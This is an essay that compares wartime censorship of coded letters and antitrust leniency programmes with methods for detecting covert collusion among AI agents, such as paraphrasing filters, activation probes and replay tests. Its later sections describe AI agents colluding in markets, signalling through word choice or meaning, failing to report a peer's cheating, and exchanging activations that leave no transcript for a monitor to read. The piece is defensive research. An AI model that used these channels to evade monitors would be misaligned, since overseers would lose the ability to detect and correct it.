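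Censors watched cables more closely, sitting in the telegraph companies' operating rooms and checking each message before it went out. The rules gave them eight options, including passing a message, delaying it, deleting part of it, paraphrasing it and suppressing it. Senders also had to give their full names. A censor who queried a cable from London signed only "George" was told that it came from the King at Buckingham Palace.

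The National Archives' *Code Section War History* describes a section of British censorship that searched for codes and double meanings, including in the letters of prisoners on both sides. ScienceBlogs' *Secret messages hidden in letters sent by prisoners of war* (2016) shows examples from a censors' training manual. In a prisoner's letter from 1918, marked words form a complaint about bad treatment and very little food. The article's writer could not see the marks even knowing the hidden message, though the reproduction may be to blame.

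### The doll letters

The best-known American case is that of Velvalee Dickinson, who owned a doll shop in New York and worked for Japan. In the first half of 1942, she sent five letters about dolls from different American cities to one address in Buenos Aires, using the names of four other women.

According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, censors picked out one letter in February because it was odd. The writer had left three "Old English dolls" at a "wonderful doll hospital". The FBI's codebreakers concluded that the dolls were probably warships and the hospital a shipyard. Another letter described a Siamese temple dancer that was "tore in the middle" but had been repaired. The codebreakers took this to be a torpedoed aircraft carrier. Dickinson had written that letter a few days after the carrier Saratoga left Puget Sound.

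The FBI found Dickinson through the other four letters, not the one the censors had discovered. These were returned, marked "Address Unknown", to the women named on the envelopes as senders, who gave them to the FBI. One of the women, who had been slow to pay for some dolls, suspected Dickinson of taking revenge. Investigators then traced one of the five letters to Dickinson's typewriter and the rest to hotels where she had stayed. Agents arrested her in January 1944. She pleaded guilty to breaking the censorship law, admitted that the dolls in the letters stood for types of ship, and received a ten-year sentence.

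The sources disagree about how much the censors contributed. In McDaniel's version, a woman in Seattle took a returned letter to the FBI in January 1942, a woman in Ohio received a similar one soon afterwards, and censors began checking all mail to the address only after that. The FBI's *The Case of the Treasonous Dolls* (2004) reports that all five letters came back, including the one that censors had intercepted.

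In every version, the investigation depended on a bad address in Argentina and on Dickinson's use of real customers' names. According to the FBI's longer account, four letters left the country without raising an alarm. One of them was written in May, three months after the censors had noticed the address, although they may have let it through on purpose.

Reading mail worked better against Ernest Lehmitz, a German agent on Staten Island. In February 1942, censors intercepted a letter from New York to a suspicious address in Spain and found a message in invisible ink. They caught his later letters too, and the FBI matched the handwriting to a baggage declaration he had filled out when he arrived from Portugal. Lehmitz received thirty years in prison. The address had given the censors a reason to test the letter, and the ink was physical proof of a hidden message, which the doll letters lacked.

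Some of the office's most valuable finds were not codes. Price said that a single message had helped the government obtain textiles worth $25 million, according to the Evening Post's *Must Be Limited* (1945), and that intercepted letters had enabled a destroyer to seize a smuggled cargo of quinine. The office also reported that no merchant ship had been lost as a result of the enemy intercepting a communication. McDaniel notes that this claim is cautiously worded. Censors rarely learned what they had missed, so they could not work out what share of the hidden messages they had caught.

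### Codes that servicemen learned before capture

Records of British prisoners' letters give some idea of how much a censor could miss. MI9, a branch of British intelligence created in December 1939, helped servicemen avoid capture or escape. It also trained selected men to send coded letters (Bond, 2015). According to The Escape Line's *The Camp Intelligence Officer* (2013), MI9 trained about 1 per cent of the army and navy, most fighter pilots and 6 per cent of other aircrew. Only a few of these men were captured, but they already shared a code with London.

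In the main code, called HK, the way a prisoner wrote the date showed whether the letter contained a message. The opening words indicated which part of the code applied, and the message was spread through ordinary family news. John Pryor, a naval officer captured during the Dunkirk evacuation, used such a code to ask for maps and passports. The hidden words in his letters came at alternating intervals of four and five words, according to the University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter*. A 200-word letter that used only this pattern could hold about 44 hidden words. If "but" or "the" appeared in a hidden word's position, it switched the reader to a more complicated system based on the alphabet.

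MI9 could also teach a code to men who were already in a camp. Some couples had agreed on simple codes before the husband left for the war, and MI9 used these to introduce better ones. Rupert Barry, the coding officer at Colditz Castle, received a set of handkerchiefs and a coded letter from his wife telling him to wash them. Washing them revealed the new codes. MI9 hired outside letter writers so that German censors would not notice the same handwriting in letters to different prisoners. American censors also used repeated handwriting as a clue.

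By early 1942, MI9 was in touch with every officers' camp in Germany, according to War History Online's *How British Intelligence Secretly Communicated With Men Inside POW Camps In WWII*. In May 1943 it received 413 messages, about 13 a day, and 47 of them confirmed the arrival of parcels with hidden contents. One month is a poor basis for estimating the wartime total. The count also excludes any messages that German censors stopped, so we can't calculate the censors' success rate from it.

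Some messages were hidden outside the text of a letter. Peter Gardner, a Spitfire pilot held at Stalag Luft III, hid tiny tissue-paper notes between photographs and their backing. The National Archives' *Second World War Captives* describes notes about food, morale and newly arrived prisoners, along with a request for powdered ink and three fine nibs for the camp's forgers. Rewording the accompanying letter would have left such a note untouched, but a censor could have found it by peeling the photograph from its backing.

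Corderman, an army officer who worked at the Office of Censorship until late 1942, thought it relatively easy to tell from a letter's tone whether it had a hidden meaning. But he could judge this method only by the letters it had caught. Prisoners' letters often sounded odd, and Pryor's son told KCUR (2013) that British intelligence warned families that some would "read a little strangely". Yet Pryor's letters passed the German censors. A prisoner under strain might write strangely for many reasons.

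The codes could be broken. Seventy years later, David McMullan, a mathematician at the University of Plymouth, recovered Pryor's messages with little information about MI9's methods. But McMullan knew the letters contained a code and had time to study them, while a censor with a sack of mail had to choose which letters were worth that effort.

### Banning anything that could carry a code

Censors who cannot tell whether a message contains a code can ban all messages of that kind. According to McDaniel, the items the Office of Censorship banned from international mail included chess games, students' grades, knitting instructions and a small child's scrawl. Telephone callers could use only English, French, Spanish or Portuguese.

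In August 1943, American and British officials also banned ordering flowers by cable or radio between the United States and Europe. They feared that a spy could use the type, number or colour of the flowers as a code. If a florist sold ten kinds of flower in four colours and in bunches of up to 25, a customer could choose from 1,000 different orders, so one order could carry about ten bits, as much as the last three digits of a bid in the American spectrum auction.

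A ban can stop a code that no censor has discovered, but it also stops innocent messages that look the same. The ban on invisible ink carried a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It was particularly awkward to enforce because many ten-year-old boys wrote secret club messages in fruit juice or vinegar, as enemy agents did, and censors could not tell the two apart. The FBI had to investigate every case, so its agents often had to explain wartime law to a boy's parents.

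The harm could be more serious for families. During the First World War, a British member of parliament complained that censors were returning letters in which relatives asked about missing soldiers, because the letters mentioned the soldiers' battalions. Hansard (1917) records the government's reply that if the battalion number was the only problem, censors usually removed it and sent the letter on. Deleting one detail did less harm than returning the whole letter, but a censor had to read the letter first.

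Businesses could not operate under a complete ban on codes. The Office of Censorship therefore approved nine commercial codes and required each message to begin with a label identifying its code. It also let some banks include "test words" to prove that a message was genuine. A test word looks arbitrary to an outsider, so a dishonest employee could in principle have used one as a signal. The office accepted this exception because the war effort depended on trade.

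A ban also can't cover every subject that might become a code. Dickinson sold dolls, so letters about dolls were normal mail for her business. The censors would have had to ban most private correspondence to rule out her method in advance.

### Rewording a telegram

The cable rules allowed American censors to paraphrase messages, but they aren't evidence that a censor ever changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". Anderson's story is best treated as an anecdote, though the mechanism it describes is sound.

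Suppose two spies agree that "dead" means a ship has sailed and "deceased" means it is still in port. If a censor picks one of the two words at random, the recipient learns nothing from it. A message that needs ten such choices will arrive intact only once in 1,024 attempts. Occasional rewording is much less effective. If the censor replaces only one such word in five with a random choice, each word has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. By a standard formula from information theory, each word can still carry about 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the spies could get their message through by repeating it.

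MI9's word-counting code would have been more fragile. One extra word near the start of a letter would have shifted every later word out of place, although London could have tried adjusting the count. But a German censor could not have reworded a prisoner's handwritten letter without forging his handwriting. Cables were easier to reword because a telegraph clerk retyped every one anyway.

The doll code would have survived almost any honest paraphrase. A censor could have changed "three Old English dolls" at a "doll hospital" to "a trio of antique dolls from England" at "a repair shop", and the letter would still have reported three warships in a shipyard. To destroy the message, the censor would have had to change the number of dolls or where they were, and the same change would have made a genuine collector's letter false.

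A faithful paraphrase therefore destroys a code when it changes the feature that carries the message. If the ordinary meaning is itself the signal, the paraphrase preserves it. Delaying messages can work against both kinds of code, because news that a ship will sail tomorrow is of little use next week, but it also holds up innocent messages.

### AI monitors that see only messages and actions

Like a wartime censor, a monitor of AI agents can often read messages but not inspect the senders, particularly when the agents belong to different companies. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) considers agents that meet on shared systems such as a marketplace, where no company can inspect another's models or private instructions. The monitor sees messages, tool calls and their timing, and sometimes only some of these.

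In one of Ghanem's examples, suppliers' agents bid for a series of contracts, and some of them secretly agree who will win each round, which requires sharing only one to three bits per round. The proposed detector measures the link between what agents write and who wins. If four suppliers are equally likely to win, the link is 0 bits when their messages are unrelated to the result and 2 bits when the wording always identifies the winner.

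The detector also shuffles the agents' identities in the records to test whether the pattern depends on who they are. It combines these results with measures of unusual wording, timing and tool use, then sets its threshold using groups known to be honest. This doesn't require knowing the code, but it does require a good sample of honest behaviour, because innocent messages can predict results too. For example, a supplier that mentions spare capacity may well bid low and win.

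The detection rates in Ghanem's paper are placeholders for experiments still to be done, so they are not evidence that the detector works. The theoretical part extends the known limits on detecting hidden text to monitors that see only some of the messages. If each message contributes separately to the evidence, a monitor that sees a quarter of the colluders' messages gets about a quarter of the evidence.

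Ghanem expects signals made by choosing among true statements to be the hardest to catch. A supplier's agent might truthfully mention either its delivery times or its guarantee, using the choice to signal whose turn it is to win. Similarly, in the work chats that Kaushik and colleagues studied, monitors usually missed partners who signaled through the meaning of ordinary remarks.

Software can read every message, which the wartime censors could not. It can also keep a record of each agent across sessions. Ghanem recommends this because colluders may leave too little evidence in any single session. The record would serve much the same purpose as the censors' watch list, but it would work only if agents kept stable identities.

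Operators can also ban free text where agents don't need it. Ghanem notes that a tool leaves less room for hidden signals if it accepts only structured entries, removes extra spaces and converts everything to a standard form. This resembles the censors' list of approved commercial codes. But an agent limited to fixed fields may have no way to report a problem the form's designer didn't foresee.

### Paraphrasing what agents write

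AI agents' messages are as easy to reword as cables. They have no handwriting and already pass through the operator's software, so a second model can paraphrase each one before delivery.

Lanham and colleagues and, separately, Roger tested the effect of paraphrasing models' own reasoning. Their results suggest that paraphrasing need not reduce accuracy much. But they provide little evidence about how well it stops collusion, because there was no sign that the reasoning contained a hidden code that paraphrasing could destroy.

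According to Ghanem, a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues showed that hidden collusion between models can survive paraphrasing, so a paraphrasing filter is not enough on its own. A filter may still be worth using, because the hiding methods that models learned most easily in *StegoBench* relied on individual word choices, which rewording should disrupt. A filter would have done little about the message boards of 2026, because they were mostly in readable English.

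Paraphrasing also introduces errors. A paraphraser might change "restart the server unless both tests pass" to "restart the server if both tests fail", but only the original calls for a restart when one test passes and the other fails. If a paraphraser made a mistake like this in one message out of 200, a project that depends on 100 messages would have only a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) of finishing without one. These errors would affect honest teams as well as colluding ones, and a monitor's false-positive rate would not include them.

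The paraphraser could leave prices, file names and computer code unchanged, since small changes there do the most damage. But exact details can also carry signals, as US West's bids did. An operator could round prices or assign new file names, as long as every honest agent gets the same change. Otherwise the agents may work with different figures or look for files that no longer exist.

Rewording can also help expose a code that it fails to destroy. In the story of the telegram, the recipient revealed the code by asking which word the sender had meant. An AI agent may not ask, but an operator can replay the conversation with different wording and see whether the agent acts differently.

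## Informers, leniency and statistical screens

A watcher can catch colluders without decoding their messages if one of them reveals the scheme or if their bids are too regular for honest bidding. Spagnolo argues in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that people who break the law together inevitably learn about each other's offences, so each is a potential witness. Leniency gives conspirators a reason to testify against each other.

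### The race to confess

Suppose an authority is investigating two companies that fix prices. If both stay silent, the authority has a 20 per cent chance of proving its case and fining each of them 100. If only one confesses, it pays nothing and its partner pays 100. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and paying nothing. The table shows the fine a company can expect.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
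|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | −20 | −100 |
| Confess | 0 | −50 |

Confessing is better whatever the partner does. Without leniency a confessor would pay the full 100, so both companies would keep quiet.

A cartel is harder to break when its members expect future profits from it. Suppose each company will earn another 50 if the investigation fails. Mutual silence is now worth 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20, which is better than confessing. But silence still costs a company 100 if its partner talks, so the choice depends on q, the chance that the partner confesses. Silence is worth 20 − 120q and confession −50q, so a company does better to confess once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

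If the cartel's future is worth less than 25 to each company, a company does better by confessing even when its partner is certain to stay silent. This is why critics often object that leniency mostly catches cartels that were already failing.

Leniency can also deter cartels that are working well, because a company that plans to undercut its partners can report them at the same time. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) models this choice. In the earlier cartel example, each company earns 10 a round by colluding, or 18 once by cheating and nothing afterwards. If the authority has a 10 per cent chance of inspecting the companies in any round and fines each colluder 40, the fine averages 4 a round, so colluding earns 10 − 4 = 6.

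| Policy | Colluding, per round | Cheating, once | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 10 | 18 | 0.44 |
| Inspections and fines | 6 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Immunity for the informer | 6 | 18 | 0.67 |
| Immunity and a reward of 40 | 6 | 58 | 0.90 |

The authority would have to raise the fine above 100 to make collusion unprofitable through inspections alone. With the reward, a fine of 40 is enough to break up a cartel of companies whose discount factor is 0.8. Spagnolo therefore argues that leniency and rewards can deter cartels with much lower penalties than ordinary enforcement requires. He would give the whole benefit to the first informer, because that creates the greatest conflict between each member's interest and the group's.

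### The American programme of 1993

The US Department of Justice first offered leniency in 1978, but it kept so much discretion that applicants could not predict how it would treat them, and very few came forward. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. It also protected that company's cooperating employees and allowed immunity during an investigation if the department still lacked the evidence to convict. Applications rose more than tenfold. Aubert and colleagues report that in 1999 alone the programme helped the department secure more in fines than in all the previous history of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. But Congress had also raised the maximum fines, so leniency alone did not cause the increase in fines.

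More convictions do not prove that there are fewer cartels. Spagnolo notes that a perfect deterrent would leave nobody to convict, and that a rise in convictions could in principle come from a rise in collusion. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tries to address this problem by modelling how discoveries should change over time and testing the model on 20 years of US cartel charges. Discoveries peaked after the new leniency programme began and then fell, which is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then deterring new ones. The later fall could also mean that surviving cartels had learned to hide. In Europe, Brenner found that the weaker 1996 programme drew out information, but found no sign of greater deterrence.

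Laboratory experiments can measure how many cartels leniency prevents from forming. In one by Hinloopen and Soetevent, which Spagnolo reviews, leniency led to fewer and shorter cartels, but convicted cartels started again just as often as without leniency. In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, participants enforced the cartel by threatening to report anyone who undercut the agreed price to the authority.

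Most cartels probably still escape detection. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, cites a 1991 estimate by Bryant and Eckard that US authorities had a 13 to 17 per cent chance of detecting a price-fixing agreement in any given year. At 15 per cent a year, they would catch 62 per cent of cartels within six years (1 − 0.85^6). But Bryant and Eckard worked from the lifespans of known cartels, so their estimate leaves out any that were never found. *A TIP OF THE ICEBERG?* (2013) uses a method ecologists use to count unseen animals, and concludes that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the companies in cartels. Davies and Ormosi estimate, on cautious assumptions, that authorities detect at most a sixth of the harm cartels could do, but that deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes.

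These figures don't show whether leniency mainly catches cartels that are already failing. This matters for deterrence, because a cartel that expects to confess only at the end can keep most of its profits. Leniency applications have also been falling. An OECD report on the decline lists private damages claims among the possible reasons, since immunity from fines doesn't stop customers from suing. The report suggests screens and whistleblowing programmes as alternatives.

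### Paying employees to report

A company may want to stay in a cartel that one of its employees would gladly leave. The US False Claims Act rewards individuals who report fraud against the government with a share of the money it recovers. Aubert and colleagues describe these shares as large enough to replace the future wages an informer gives up. They argue that rewarding employees for informing can deter cartels more effectively than rewarding companies, partly because a company then has to worry that anyone who knows about the cartel might report it.

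The threat can also harm honest companies, whose managers may share less information internally, keep staff they would otherwise replace, or avoid useful cooperation with competitors. Rewards have no effect on purely tacit coordination, which creates no evidence for an informer to hand over.

### Screens and false alarms

Statistical screens look for signs of collusion without relying on an informer. Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators who look for suspiciously similar prices and for several companies holding back capacity at the same time. In public procurement, researchers have trained programs to recognise cartels from how the bids are spread and whether the winners take turns. Some of these programs still work when only some of the bidders collude, or when officials use them in a different country.

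A simple screen for identical bids would have flagged those that helped expose the electrical equipment conspiracy, because companies that calculate sealed bids separately should rarely arrive at the same figure. That screen would have missed the switchgear manufacturers' rota, which gave each contract a clear winner, but a test for rotation might have caught it. Even the identical bids were only a reason to investigate, and insiders' testimony was needed to establish who had agreed to what.

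Suppose an authority screens 10,000 groups of bidders, of which 1 per cent collude. The screen catches 90 per cent of the colluding groups and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 90 guilty groups and 495 innocent ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged groups are guilty. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 guilty and about 25 innocent groups would fail both, and about 77 per cent of the groups that failed both would be guilty. In practice the mistakes may well coincide, because honest companies that buy from the same supplier can look suspicious on several tests.

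Courts have been wary of statistical evidence on its own. When the European Commission treated parallel prices for wood pulp as proof of collusion, the European Court of Justice overruled it.

### Rules that make collusion harder

An authority can also change the rules of a market without accusing anyone. Open auctions suit colluders because bidders can signal in one round and retaliate in the next, as US West did. Sealed bids prevent this, but they help less if officials later announce every bid, as they did for the electrical manufacturers. Keeping the bids secret afterwards would make it harder for a cartel to detect members who cheat on it, but easier for a corrupt official to favour a friend.

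Authorities can limit announcements too. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission stopped container shipping companies from publishing price rises they were not bound to carry out. New competitors may disrupt collusion as much as any rule. France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. Each of the three then launched a low-cost brand.

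Operators of AI agents can go further, because they control nearly everything the agents see. Idowu and colleagues suggest measures including simultaneous moves, delayed or combined reports of what others did, changing pseudonyms and frequent reshuffling of teams. But agents on a shared project may need to know what their colleagues have just done. Changing pseudonyms would also hide repeat offenders from a monitor unless the operator kept a private record of which agent used which pseudonym.

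Mixing models from different developers is a less certain remedy. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which more varied agents colluded less, but mixing models did not reliably make Lee's markets more competitive.

### An enforced rule and a written one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) combined a screen with automatic penalties. Two AI agents each ran a company that could make the same two products. The agents chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. They could not exchange messages, but both could gain by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

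Some pairs played without rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. For a third set of pairs, a program looked for signs of collusion, such as simultaneous changes in output or one company dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fined the company 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort suspended it. The researchers used three models in six pairings and ran 90 simulations under each regime.

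| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

With the written ban, severe collusion occurred in only five fewer runs out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. For two GPT-5 Mini agents, average severity was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered average severity for all six pairings, including the three that mixed models. Mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion by itself.

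According to the researchers, the threat of a fine is large enough to deter collusion if the chance of a penalty times its cost is at least the gain from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the chance of a penalty is 25 per cent, the penalty must cost at least 400. In the experiment, the threat alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

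The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the program fined agents for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. They also received a notice each round listing what the program was watching for and how to return to good standing, so clearer instructions may explain some of the effect. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines. Researchers could check the improvement by rescoring the same runs with a measure that had no role in the penalties, such as the prices customers paid.

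### Leniency for agents

The fines could work because the agents had instructions to maximise profit and kept running the same companies. Outside a simulation, an authority may not know whom to fine. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but an AI system's collusion may come from a training run that nobody can identify.

Immunity also gives no incentive to an agent that can escape punishment by restarting under a new name. Idowu and colleagues nevertheless suggest letting the first agent that stops colluding and hands over its logs keep its earnings, with smaller benefits for those that follow. They also suggest that the operator could pay a bounty to agents that report their peers, or employ agents whose only job is to look for collusion.

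An agent that has drifted into high prices by trial and error may not know it is colluding, so it has nothing to confess. Banerjee (2023), as described by Idowu and colleagues, proposes a scheme that needs no confession because it protects the first seller to cut its price. The platform promises to make up that seller's lost income if the others then cut their prices to punish it. If every seller believes the promise, each has a reason to cut first and the platform should never have to pay.

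Bounties create a motive for false reports. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), agents that report collusion must put down a deposit, which they lose if the report proves invalid. If the deposit is 70 and the reward 30, reporting pays only when the agent is more than 70 per cent sure that its report will be found valid (70/(70 + 30)). A larger deposit would discourage more false accusations, but also more honest witnesses with incomplete evidence. Agents could still collude and take turns informing on each other for the rewards. Aubert and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that the authority watches an industry closely forever after a report, and such monitoring again requires agents with stable identities.

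### Agents that report their peers

Some agents report misconduct without any reward. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. In 140 teams, a scripted fourth member said in the team chat that it had cheated to pass the test and that everyone did. The researchers checked whether the agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user.

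Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed the cheat in 90 per cent of its reports, or 97 per cent when told that a human auditor was reading the chat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed it in 87 per cent either way. The other five models reported the cheat between 0 and 20 per cent of the time. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its failure to report is not evidence of whether it would be willing to. Across all models, reporting rose only from 29 to 31 per cent when an auditor was announced, which may be chance.

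The two Claude models in this experiment never cheated and lost nothing by reporting, whereas leniency is meant for agents that have taken part and stand to lose by talking. The closest evidence on such agents comes from OpenAI's message board, where METR found no agent that told a human. Different developers trained the models in the two cases, so the difference in reporting may reflect their training as much as their situation. Testing single agents would not settle the matter either, because a group need not share the safety properties of its members, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out.

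*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to report wrongdoing even if this breaks a duty of secrecy to an organisation. An agent can report a teammate to their operator without breaking such a duty, but a pricing agent that reports collusion would have to break it, because its operator profits from the high prices and only an outside authority would want the report.

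### What an agent would have to value

Leniency works only if an agent cares about something the operator can grant or take away, such as its score, computing budget or permission to continue. One way to test this is to remove the reward and see whether the agent keeps colluding, as *Sticky Collusion* (2026) does in experiments that also replace the agent's partner or impose a penalty. If an agent keeps colluding after it stops gaining anything, an offer to protect its gains will not tempt it to confess.

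The agent must also care less about its partner than about itself. Suppose that in the first version of the game, each player counts the other's fine at a fraction w of its own. If the partner stays silent, confessing costs 100w and staying silent costs 20 + 20w, so silence is better when w exceeds 0.25. Rival companies are probably well below that level, but agents with a common goal may count a partner's loss as much as their own.

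Finally, the agent has to believe the promise of immunity. American companies seldom confessed under the 1978 programme because they could not predict what would follow. To keep its promise to a model, an operator would have to leave the model in service after it admitted to colluding. The operator has a strong reason to retrain or withdraw it instead, and a model that expects this has no immunity to gain by confessing.

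## Looking inside the model and replaying the conversation

An operator can examine an AI agent in ways that no guard or censor could examine a person, even when the operator cannot get the agent to confess. The operator can record the model's internal activity while it writes a message, rerun the same moment with the message changed, or read the model's chain of thought.

### How a probe for collusion works

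As a model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. To train an activation probe, researchers collect these lists from messages by colluding agents and by honest ones. They fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluding agents and low for honest ones. They can then score any new message by applying the same weights to its activations.

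A monitor then has to combine the scores of several agents. Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, measured in standard deviations above a typical honest message. The simplest rule takes the highest score. A more careful rule compares the average of k suspects with the average of the other n − k agents and divides the difference by √(1/k + 1/(n − k)), because averages over small groups vary more by chance. The top agent alone gets 2.1, the top two 3.1, the top three 2.4 and the top four 1.7, so the monitor suspects the first two without needing to know the number of colluders in advance.

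Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluders shared information about the cards through public signals. On each of four models, the best way of combining the probes' scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 without further training. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing examples from the committees, caught only 11 of 20 games with collusion. But no single way of combining the scores was best on every task, so an operator who must choose one beforehand may do worse.

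### What the probes had learned

In these tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, separated the two by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused.

Their committees had three to eight agents, all running the model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and the one the colluders wanted. Refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as colluders, word for word, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published detector, which flagged 88 per cent of colluders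 and 85 per cent of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among the innocent examples. Before the vote, it caught 86 per cent of attempts to collude at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But it could have done so by detecting the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts. The researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text, left the agents' public messages unchanged, and recomputed the activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

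Part of the fall may have come from testing the probe on a kind of input that was not in its training data. More of the signal also remained when the test was repeated on a second task and two other models, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80. But a separate comparison also showed a drop. The probe flagged 90 per cent of groups whose colluders acted on their instruction, and 59 per cent of groups whose colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

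The timing of the test can also inflate a result. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote. Comparisons with text monitors can mislead too, because the probe's lead came largely from its access to the private instruction. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, and even a program that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts.

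An operator who can read the prompts doesn't need a probe to find an instruction. A probe would be useful if the instruction came from someone else, for example through a hacked agent or text planted in the agent's input, or if the agent had acquired the goal in training.

### Decisions and trained goals

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them joining was optional. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Because every agent had the instruction, a probe trained on their choices couldn't use it to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The table compares this probe's AUROC with that of the earlier probe.

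| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and instructed refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The activations therefore contain some trace of the decision, but too little for a good alarm. The best version of this second probe caught 45 per cent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 100 groups out of 10,000 colluded, it would raise 45 true alarms and 99 false ones. Its worst mistakes were flagging honest agents that had coordinated in private, and training it on more examples did not help.

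Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. In a pilot, agents with this training voted for the target option 96 per cent of the time, and agents with similar but honest training never did. The first probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and with an AUROC of 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the option in public.

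At its old threshold, however, this probe flagged every group with the trained goal and also 21 per cent of the groups with honest training. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of the honest groups, but it caught only 14 per cent of the groups with the trained goal. An operator would have to reset the threshold using honest traffic, which doesn't require examples of collusion. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to some other effect of training the model on colluders' replies.

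Collusion that agents develop by themselves is harder to detect with a probe. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to records of agents that had colluded openly without instructions, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier based on the agents' words reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the scheme in their messages.

### Putting an outsider in the partner's seat

An agent may act differently when an operator replays a conversation with one message reworded, but any reader may react to a change of tone. Kevin Denamganaï, in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, adds a comparison to rule out this innocent explanation. A fresh instance of the same model, the outsider, takes the partner's role with the same public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes. If the wording carries a code,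 rewording it should change the partner's action but not the outsider's.

Suppose the partner keeps its price in four of five replays of the original message and lowers it in one. After the rewording, it keeps its price in one and lowers it in four. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares, is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's choices don't change, its distance is 0, and the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6. Replies vary by chance, so the test replays the unchanged message twice and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce.

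Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. In some, the first letter of one seller's message signaled to a second seller whether to hold or lower its price. A script generated the first seller's messages so that the letter was independent of the message's meaning. The table shows the gap in six situations.

| Situation | Gap | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
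| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, with a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The gap was large in every situation with the code and close to zero in the others. By comparison, a monitor that read all the sellers' messages flagged nine of the ten markets that had no collusion. The outsider reacted slightly when the first seller stated an intention openly, so the small gaps there don't simply mean that it ignored the messages.

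The test cannot detect the collusion in the second row. The two sellers had a reason to collude but sent no signal, so there was no hidden wording to disturb. The test also misses signals carried by a message's meaning, because they survive any faithful rewording. If the convention is in the model's weights, the outsider shares it and the gap shrinks. Denamganaï suggests comparing the result with that of an outsider from another developer.

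A gap shows that the partner uses a private channel, but two colleagues with an innocent shorthand might also have one. The colluders in the experiment did not know about the test, and the researcher had supplied their code. Replay also took 46 replies per decision in the later markets (7,360 replies for 160 decisions), so an operator would probably save it for conversations that already look suspicious.

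### Agents that exchange internal states

Some agents can communicate without words, by passing activations straight into another model's input. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) cite reports that this makes teams three to seven times faster and cuts the text they generate by roughly 50 to 80 per cent. Passing activations also leaves nothing in the transcript for a monitor to read.

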